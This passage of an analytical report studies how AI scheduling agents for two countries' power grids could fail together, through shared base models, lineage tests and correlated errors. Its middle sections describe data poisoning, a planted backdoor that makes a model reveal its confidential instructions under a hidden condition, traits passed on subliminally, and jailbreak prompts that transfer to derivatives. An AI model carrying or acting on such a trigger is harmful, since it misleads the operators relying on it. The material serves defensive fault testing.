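It could still show B whether A's model is a direct child of the base, as A's documents say. B's operator relied on that claim to rule out a flaw introduced by the regional consortium, and would have to consider the flaw again if A's contractor had started from the consortium's model. The contractor could measure the likelihoods inside the air gap and hand over only the results. Comparing weights is better if they are available. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every parent-child link in every tree by measuring distances between weights, although the distances don't show which model is the parent.

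### Comparing outputs

Output tests need the least access to the models. Ogawa and colleagues describe a method by Nikolic and colleagues in which the tester gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they predict the same next word. The tester then repeats this with control models known to be unrelated. If the suspect pair agrees significantly more often than the controls do, the tester concludes that one probably derives from the other. PhyloLM, by Yax and colleagues, builds a family tree of models from similarities in their generated text.

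Neither method shows which model descends from the other, because each measures only how similar the two are. Ogawa and colleagues adapted the agreement count to their family trees and supplied the true base model to fix the direction. The adapted count found the right parent for 62% of models with training examples and 51% with fresh ones. Finding the exact parent is harder than deciding whether two models are related at all, so these figures probably understate how well output tests detect relatedness. Unrelated models also give many of the same answers, so a poor choice of controls can make ordinary agreement look like descent.

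Output tests are most useful for deciding whether to seek further evidence. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe a model's owner first comparing the two models' behaviour and then, if the result is suspicious, seeking the other model's weights through legal channels. They also consider developers who falsely claim that their model derives from a well-known one. A grid operator also has to allow for developers who hide a model's ancestry, since a contractor selling "sovereign" AI has a reason not to disclose that its model derives from a foreign one.

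### Why distillation can escape a weight test

A distilled model, the student, starts with its own weights and receives only answers from the model it imitates, the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers, but very different weights can produce the same answer, so the student's weights need not come to resemble the teacher's. A test that compares weights should therefore identify the student's starting model but miss its teacher.

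Chen and colleagues tested one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. It scored 0.999 against the original Qwen model. They didn't compare it with R1, so the experiment confirms only that the base model is still detectable after distillation. The claim that the teacher model isn't detectable is an inference from how distillation works.

An output test might show that the student behaves like the teacher, but it couldn't easily distinguish distillation from training on the same public text. For A's model, the best evidence would be a record of what produced the training data. Comparing A's weights with the base's would not reveal which unnamed model wrote the practice work orders.

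### Two disputes in South Korea

South Korea's from-scratch rule meant that its government had to judge ancestry in January 2026, at the first evaluation in its national model project.

The technology news site Digital Today reported that Naver's entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process. On 15 January, the science ministry disqualified Naver even though it had passed the benchmark tests. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry accepted open-source tools but required teams to train every part of their models from fresh starting values (newly initialised weights).

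The dispute here was about the rule, and the facts were settled without a fingerprint. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that Naver's audio encoder also came from Qwen. In Naver's defence, they add that the encoders are separate networks feeding the main model, and that the government clarified its rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the important question was whether a country could modify and run the model independently.

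That is a reasonable test of sovereignty, but the right to modify an encoder doesn't remove a flaw in it. A tester looking for shared faults would have to treat Naver's model as partly related to Qwen. A flaw in the encoder could affect an agent that reads photographs or scanned permits, but not one that reads only text. Comparing only the main language models could miss the connection, so the tester has to compare each network in the system separately.

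The dispute over Upstage was about a factual question, whether its Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 1 January, the chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed on LinkedIn that it did. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he cited a 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, which are weights that rescale the signals passing through a layer.

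Upstage replied the next day at a public session in Seoul, where its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion. He said the compared parameters made up about 0.0004% of the model, according to Asia Business Daily. In a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 400,000.

The bigger problem was the measure, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If all the numbers are positive and close to the same average, the two lists point in nearly the same direction whatever their finer pattern. For two unrelated lists with the same average and the same spread, the expected result is roughly

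cosine similarity ≈ average² ÷ (average² + spread²)

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the spread is 18% of the average, this comes to about 0.97 with no common ancestry at all. Sionic AI later made the same point about its own claim. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original similarity as 0.99, the company explains that LayerNorm weights stay mostly positive and concentrated in many language models. It concludes that the figure means little without a baseline from other pairs of models. Chen and colleagues' test avoids this particular trap, because a correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing the patterns.

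The failure of this argument didn't show that Upstage had trained its model from scratch. Digital Today reported that, to show this, the company offered its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Logs show how the model's errors fell over time. A model trained from scratch produces nonsense at first, while one built on GLM would be competent from the start. Someone could invent a log, but a consistent series of checkpoints is much harder to fake. An examiner with enough computing power could rerun the training between two checkpoints and see whether the first leads to the second.

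The Korea Times reports that a panel of ten outside specialists reviewed all five teams' technical reports and training logs, and that Upstage advanced to the next round. Such records can show where a model's weights came from, but reviewers also need access to the training data to rule out that it included another model's answers. A model trained from scratch can therefore pass a test of its origin and still have learned a foreign model's mistakes.

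### How faults get into a base model and survive

A very small amount of bad data may be enough to put a fault into a base model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with poisoned documents, which are texts written to teach a model a hidden behaviour. The number needed stayed nearly constant, at about 250, for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

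The planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. The experiment doesn't show that the same number would work for subtler behaviour or much larger models. If the result generalises, two countries that train separate models on the same public web text could both pick up the fault. An ancestry test would find no link between the models, because they would share data but no weights.

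Such a fault can survive in a model's derivatives. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model on coding tasks and planted a behaviour that made it reveal its confidential standing instructions under a hidden condition. They then fine-tuned it on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic. The planted behaviour had worked almost every time before this fine-tuning, and it still worked about 40% of the time afterwards. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the fault.

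The 40% figure comes from one planted behaviour and one kind of further training, so it isn't a general survival rate. It is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an agent that met the hidden condition five times would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of misbehaving at least once. Training that cuts the per-attempt rate by more than half can therefore still leave a system that is almost certain to fail eventually.

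There is also evidence that models inherit faults nobody planted. Ogawa and colleagues cite a finding by Tan and colleagues that prompts developed to get around a base model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models. An attacker who has studied the public base therefore has a head start against both A and B.

A trait can also pass between models that share an ancestor through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that seemed to refer to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. In the owl experiment, this student model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Tendencies towards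 harmful answers passed on in a similar way, and traits also passed through computer code.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If the teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs will pull the student's weights in the teacher's general direction, whatever the outputs are about. With different starting weights, the same step wouldn't be expected to reproduce the trait.

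Subliminal learning makes it more important to identify the model that generated A's practice work orders. If that model descends from the same base as A's, it could have passed on a bad habit through work orders that every reviewer would call correct. If it has a different base, a fault would more likely have to pass through the content of the orders, where reviewers have a better chance of spotting it. Either way, B would have the fault only if it had used the same source or one with the same flaw, so A's contractor should be asked for the model's name and base.

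### Further training can fix some faults and add others

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared two related models on recognising malicious computer scripts. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a derivative of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on cybersecurity.

On 74 matched pairs of harmless and malicious scripts, Llama classified 95.3% of the scripts correctly and Foundation-Sec classified all of them correctly. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, so the security training seems to have removed some of Llama's mistakes.

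Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to change their appearance but not what they did. Across three sets of these scripts, Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153, while Llama missed none. The specialised model had apparently learned to rely on the usual spelling of certain commands. Fetterman warns that the results do not estimate how often such misses occur in practice, because the failures came from small groups of scripts chosen to probe particular weaknesses. The results do show that a derivative can do better than its relative on a standard test but worse on cases the test leaves out.

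Instructing the model did not reliably fix the problem. Telling Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose fixed one group of misses, but on 43 rewritten scripts it raised misses from 5 to 12.

Fetterman found that the decision depended on the same early component and the same later layer in both models. Foundation-Sec had kept Llama's mechanism for recognising malicious scripts. In the missed cases examined most closely, the evidence of malice still appeared inside the model, but later processing reversed its effect. A model can therefore share machinery with its ancestor and still have a new fault.

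Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base model, but also explains that Foundation-Sec was built from the plain Llama 3.1 8B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, so the two models are siblings. The misses may be new in Foundation-Sec, or it may have inherited them from the plain base while Meta's training removed them from the Instruct model. Only testing the plain base could show which explanation is right.

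### A fault test for A and B

To find out how much of the base model's faulty behavior remains in their models, A and B can run the same test on the base model, A's derivative and B's derivative. B should also test the consortium's model to find out at which stage of training a fault appeared or disappeared.

The test cases should start with the three unsafe work orders that A's agent cleared. The testers then vary one thing at a time, such as the name of the equipment, the wording of the form or where in the record a line is listed as live. They also add cases based on the base's known weaknesses, and many ordinary orders, because a test made up only of known failures can't reveal new ones.

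All the models should run on the same inference engine with the same instructions and numerical precision, and the switching records should be pasted into the prompt. Otherwise a broken tool or a difference in software could look like a fault in the weights. Each country then repeats the test with the settings it uses in service, since compression may have changed the model. If a base model doesn't follow instructions, a few solved examples in the prompt can show it what to do. Replacing it with the developer's chat version would introduce the same sibling problem as in Fetterman's comparison.

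For each derivative, the testers compute two shares:

retained faults = cases that both the base and the derivative fail ÷ cases that the base fails

new faults = cases that the derivative fails but the base passes ÷ cases that the base passes

Suppose there are 400 cases, and the base fails 80 of them. The results might look like this:

| | Base, second run | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|---|
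| Failures among the 80 cases the base failed | 76 (95%) | 48 (60%) | 28 (35%) |
| Failures among the 320 cases the base passed | 4 (1%) | 16 (5%) | 8 (2.5%) |

The base is run twice because models don't always give the same answer. Some of the original 80 failures were partly due to chance, and a derivative would pass a few of those even if training had changed nothing. Here, a derivative can realistically be expected to retain at most 95% of the failures.

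B's model has lost most of the base's faults but still has 28 of the 80 tested. With so few cases, the true share it retains could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 46%. The overlap with A matters more to B's operator than the exact percentage. If the two models had lost faults independently, both would fail about 17 of the 80 cases (0.60 × 0.35 × 80). If the testers instead count 24, most of the faults that B has inherited are also in A's model, and these are the first ones to fix or guard against.

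Two models can fail the same cases because the cases are hard, even if neither model inherited the failures. The testers should also run a model with a different base on the same 80 cases. If it fails 50% of them, A's 60% is only weak evidence that A's model got its failures from the base. If it fails 5%, inheritance is a much better explanation.

The two countries can run this test without giving up their weights or maintenance records, by exchanging the invented test cases on a disk and reporting which ones each model failed. The more serious limitation is that a test finds a hidden behaviour only if one of the cases triggers it. Wen and colleagues tried three existing detection tools on their planted behaviours. The tools either missed them or worked only under particular settings, although a tester who knew what kind of condition to look for could have designed a test that found them.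 B's operator can use a good result to rule out the failures seen in A, but not to conclude that the base has no planted ones.

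## Measuring shared errors in models with different ancestors

If B's operator can't rule out a hidden fault in the shared base, it can replace B's model with one of separate lineage. That would remove any flaw B inherited from the base's weights, but it wouldn't make A's and B's failures independent, because researchers have repeatedly found that even unrelated models make correlated mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

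Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. To measure shared errors, researchers can take only the questions that both models got wrong and count how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Some of these matches are luck. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that spread their errors evenly would match a third of the time. The usual correction is

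corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models match on 60% of such questions, the score is (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the 60% average among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions for Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. The paper also used a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Models there agreed on 42% of shared errors, against 13% expected by chance, or about 0.34 after correcting for chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

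Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on their errors more than other models did. On Hugging Face, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about seven percentage points to agreement. Even after Kim and colleagues allowed for such links, pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. B's operator should run the ancestry tests on a replacement model too before treating it as unrelated.

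Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different score. It covers all the questions, so the chance term has to include the times when both models are right:

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. Two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 52% of them by chance. If they actually agreed on 70%, the corrected score would be (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands were more alike. Models were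 only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

Both corrections assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is usually false because people who write exam questions try to include a tempting mistake. Suppose a model that gets a question wrong picks the tempting option 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Two such models would give the same answer on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the questions they both get wrong, more than the Helm average, with no other connection between them. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong for giving the same answer. As models make fewer real errors, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could account for some of the trend with accuracy.

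In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for the tempting answers. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question leads models that get it wrong to the same answer, and removed that effect from the pair's score. The corrected score was smaller but still positive, at around 0.14. It can't be compared directly with 0.40, because it also counts questions that only one of the two models got wrong. It still includes the effect of questions that are hard for every model, since the correction uses each model's overall error rate.

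The distinction matters less to B's operator than to a researcher. If both countries' models make the same easy mistake, both grids are in trouble, whether or not the models learned it from the same source.

### Similar prose and similar forecasts

Two other findings often come up as evidence that models from different companies are nearly the same, and both are weaker than they look.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models requests with no single right answer. When 25 models each answered a request for a metaphor about time 50 times, most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river". The researchers also measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Across 100 requests, different models' answers to the same request were 71% to 82% similar on average. Pairs picked at random from all the answers scored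 between 10% and 20%, though most of those pairs were answers to different requests.

This shows that models write alike, but not that they fail alike. Tieman and Markou used the same kind of request to test whether models with more similar answers share more errors. The pairs whose answers were closest in meaning had almost the same level of shared errors as the pairs whose answers were furthest apart (0.141 and 0.139). A comparison based on text compression predicted shared errors better. It measures how much space a program saves by compressing two models' answers together, which picks up repeated patterns in the text whatever its meaning, and then removes the effect of how often each character occurs. By this measure, shared errors fell from 0.167 in the most similar pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. The comparison takes little compute, so an operator could use it as a first screen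 of candidate models, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had a correlation of 0.77. After Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average correlation was 0.78.

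The trouble is that each pair of errors contains the same outcome. Suppose that half the questions end in yes, and two people choose their forecasts at random, scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their forecasts have nothing to do with each other or with the outcomes. Their errors would still have a correlation of

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. A value of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of a shared bias by itself. Spiro compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. It is more telling that all three models leaned the same way, overestimating the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

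### The Knight–Leveson experiment, with people and with coding agents

Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because researchers can run them on a million inputs and record every failure. Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

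In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The program used radar points and a list of geometric conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

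In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding products, which ran 23 models between them, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entrance test as in 1986, which required correct output on all 200 random cases. Each of the 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

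Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, 20 failed fewer than a thousand times, and one failed 10,469 times.

| | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more of the 48 programs failed | 115.36 | 429 |
| The same, among the 18 Python programs | 23.97 | 419 |
| The same, among the 17 Rust programs | 4.91 | 419 |
| The same, among the 13 Pascal programs | 2.70 | 419 |
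| Average failures of a majority vote of three programs | about 0.3 | 130.99 |

The 0.3 follows roughly from the first row. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, so 115 expected coincidences come to about 0.1 per pair, or 0.3 for the three pairs in a three-program vote.

The repeated 419 suggests that 18 of the programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. The published totals fit together exactly if that is so and two of the other programs share about ten more failures. A vote of three programs would then fail on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of the three belong to the 18. No vote of three failed on more than 419. If two countries had each picked one of the 48 programs at random, the chance that both programs contained this flaw would have been about one in seven.

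Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. On average, a single program failed 387.44 times and a vote among three programs failed 130.99 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

The one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387.44 average, which falls to 173 without it. Voting helped largely because two better programs could outvote that one. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two of the 27 perfect programs, so they couldn't have lost a vote. Of the 7,000 groups with two or more fallible programs, 5,452 (78%) failed on at least one input. Voting gave poor protection against mistakes that many programs shared.

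The experiment covers one specification. Each combination of product, model and language produced only one program, so another run would give different counts. The choice of product also mattered, as none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more tasks, testing 12 models on 224 problems from programming contests. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that would be expected if their failures were independent. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from the same model and 44% when they came from at least two models. The best pair of models didn't beat the best single model.

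Contrary to the results from the question sets, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker models shared. The researchers didn't test the largest models available. It is therefore still unclear whether better models will fail more alike or less alike, and the answer may depend on the task.

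### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

The 1986 result shows that failures can be correlated without shared weights or a shared training run, because the programmers worked separately and their programs still failed together. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically a year earlier that this alone is enough to correlate the failures of teams that never meet.

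Most of the shared failures in the 2026 repetition came from a geometry problem. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them, so these programs could report that the points didn't fit when they did. The faults in the 1986 programs had also clustered in the geometry.

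Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems to blame the specification too much for the circle error, which is an ordinary mathematical shortcut. They did find a real ambiguity elsewhere, in a condition on an angle. It can be calculated in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers once the program rounds its numbers, and the failing programs used a different method from the reference program. Any reader can misinterpret an ambiguous specification, so changing the model doesn't reliably help.

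Researchers most often attribute shared errors to shared training data, though they have tested this explanation the least. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that buying from a different vendor changes the weights and some of the training methods, but usually not the public text that both vendors' models were trained on. Some shared biases may come from people. Spiro found that before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to be wrong about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, but this result is based on only five subject areas and could be due to chance.

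Companies also use similar methods to make models helpful. One is preference training, in which a model learns to favour the answers that people or other models rated higher. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared versions of two models saved before and after this training. They ran several copies of each version on questions about popular misconceptions. After the training, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion.

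Because these were copies of one model, the experiment doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. In a separate test, Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The second figure matches the corrected agreement on Helm by coincidence, since the two measure different things. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with this later training contributing to the similarity but doesn't prove it.

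If B adopted a new model, several of these causes would remain. For example, if a supplier's form is unclear about whether a line is live, two unrelated models may well misread it in the same way. Rewriting the form would help both countries and would probably cost less than a new model.

### Do test results say anything about failures in service?

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and programming puzzles, which a grid operator could reasonably say don't resemble a maintenance schedule. Question writers choose questions that models find hard, while most work orders are routine. An agent can also look up a record, whereas a model taking an exam has to guess.

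There is also a more basic mismatch, because a work order can only be approved or rejected. If two models both get an unsafe order wrong, both must have approved it, so they agree on 100% of their shared errors. Chance agreement is also 100%, so the corrected score becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the measure behind the 60% figure is meaningless for A and B. They need to know whether the two models get the same orders wrong.

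The Knight–Leveson experiments did measure that, and so did Nogueira and colleagues, so the case for shared failure doesn't depend on multiple-choice exams. Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to office work, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error.

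There is less evidence on agents. *ProbeAgent* (2026) covers 1,244 failures that the researchers could explain, across 22 combinations of a model and the software around it. Related combinations shared more kinds of failure, but some specific errors persisted when the model or software changed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that leaving out a required tool call accounted for 52% to 57% of failures in three leading models from OpenAI and Google. Changing the agent software made a difference of only two or three percentage points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which analyses 6,028 failed runs, wrong facts and programming errors were among the main problems for all three of the leading models tested.

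The last two studies compare types of failure, not whether agents fail on the same tasks. Two agents could each skip a safety check on one order in ten and never skip it on the same order. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study that counted joint failures among three agents that sorted cases by urgency. Their errors coincided 3.53 times as often as they would have if the agents had been independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model or tools may fail together, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

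The objection is therefore right about the numbers. Nobody can take 0.40 from a leaderboard and apply it to a power grid. But the tests do give B's operator good reason not to assume that a different developer means independent failures, and the two countries can measure the overlap on their own kind of work. Ghanem proposes a suitable ratio for pairs of models in which one writes software and the other checks it. Adapted to two schedulers, it is

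coincident-failure ratio = share of orders that both models fail ÷ (share that A's model fails × share that B's model fails)

A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. Suppose that A's model fails 60 of 2,000 invented work orders and B's current model also fails 60, and 30 of the failures are shared. Independence would give 1.8 shared failures, so the ratio is about 17. A candidate from another developer fails 40, including 12 that A's model also fails. Independence would give 1.2, so the ratio is 10. Switching to the candidate would be worthwhile because it would cut shared failures from 30 to 12, but its failures would still be far from independent of A's.

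The set should include many awkward orders, such as incomplete forms and readings at the edge of the normal range. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, so a test with only routine orders could make the two models look more independent than they are.

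## Estimating the chance of simultaneous failure

The coincident-failure ratio of 17 for A's and B's current models comes from a test on invented work orders. A grid operator instead needs the chance that both agents will fail in the same year. No table gives that figure, but the dependency list and the test results together are enough to estimate a rough range.

The operator first has to decide what counts as a failure. Monitoring systems mostly record outages, but an AI system can answer every request on time and still be wrong, as Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on British financial firms. In one of Shelby's examples, a credit-scoring model keeps scoring applicants promptly while a change in the firm's customers makes the scores less and less accurate. Shelby advises firms to define in advance how inaccurate the outputs may become before the service counts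 as having failed. For A and B, suppose an agent fails in a given year if it approves at least one job on a live line. An uptime log would not have recorded A's failure.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often divide a unit's failures into those from causes that hit every unit together and those from causes peculiar to that unit. The share from common causes is called β (beta). If each site fails with probability p in a year, a common cause strikes with probability βp, and each site fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. Adding the two ways in which both can fail gives approximately

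P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so the total is about 0.00108, or once in 925 years. If the sites were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. Common causes account for only a tenth of each site's failures but about 93% of the joint risk.

Engineers have a rough idea of β for hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites 1981 work by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a three-unit system that needs at least two working units and may fail no more than once in a thousand demands. Each unit could fail 18 times in a thousand demands if the units were independent, but only about five times with realistic common causes.

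The value of β for a pair of systems changes when the systems improve. Suppose the operators of A and B each test their own settings more thoroughly and halve their local failures. The common causes remain, so β rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the joint probability falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00102. An operator who kept β at 0.1 and entered the lower failure rate would wrongly conclude that the joint risk had nearly halved. Ordinary quality work may also remove some common faults, in which case β would rise less, but Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

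The model also assumes that a common cause disables every unit. This makes no difference with two sites, but with ten it overstates the chance of losing all of them. More detailed models assign separate shares to causes that hit two units, three units and so on, but need more data.

### Why difficult inputs make failures coincide

Sites that share no components can still have a β above zero, because some inputs are hard for all of them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) quantifies this effect with a model of separately written programs.

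Probability may seem out of place here, because a conventional program that mishandles an input will mishandle it every time. The uncertainty is in which inputs arrive and when, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. For each possible input, let θ (theta) be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. Difficult inputs have a high θ.
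2. Choose two programs at random. Since neither choice affects the other, both programs fail on that input with probability θ × θ, or θ².
3. Average over the inputs that arrive in service. One program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ. Two programs fail together with probability E[θ²].
4. By definition, the variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives the result.

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

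The first term is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Suppose 10% of inputs each cause a tenth of all programs to fail, and the other 90% cause no failures. The average failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so two independent programs would fail together with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high.

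The effect can be large even when no input is very difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Two programs would still fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee invented that distribution because they had no data, but later experiments, including the one with 48 programs written by coding agents, have also found more simultaneous failures than independence would produce.

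The result is an average over all the pairs that might have been chosen. Any particular pair may do better or worse, and two programs that fail on no inputs in common will never fail together. The formula therefore can't replace testing the two agents the operator has.

Eckhardt and Lee's model also assumes that both programs receive the same input, but A's agent never sees B's work orders. A similar model by Hughes, which Littlewood describes, fits two countries better. It concerns identical hardware, such as two emergency pumps, and replaces difficult inputs with stressful operating conditions. If one pump has failed, conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too.

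For the grid agents, θ can stand for the chance that an agent of this kind fails in a particular month, given that month's weather, equipment and paperwork. If both countries always face the same conditions, the formula applies in full. If their conditions are unrelated, the variance term disappears, and so does this source of correlation. A and B are somewhere in between, because a heatwave or a supplier's new form would affect both grids, but most of the daily work on one grid is unrelated to the work on the other.

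### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different development method, so that an input may be difficult for one method and easy for the other. Each input now has two difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂, and

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

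The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. If inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose each method has trouble with 10% of inputs, and fails on those with probability 0.1. The joint probability depends on how far the two groups of difficult inputs overlap:

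| Inputs difficult for both methods | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.0005 |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.0001, as under independence |
| None | 0 |

The result in the last row is hard to achieve. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a non-negative covariance likely, but adds that the outcome can't be worse than Eckhardt and Lee's.

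A second language model from a different supplier does not count as a different method in this sense, since both models may misread the same badly worded form. A conventional program could instead look up the line number and reject the job if the switching record lists the line as live. Bad wording would not affect it, though it could fail on a mistyped line number that a language model might notice. The program and a language model would therefore be more likely to fail on different orders than two language models would.

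### How many independent sites are ten sites worth?

With more than two countries, analysts sometimes express correlation as an effective number of independent sites:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

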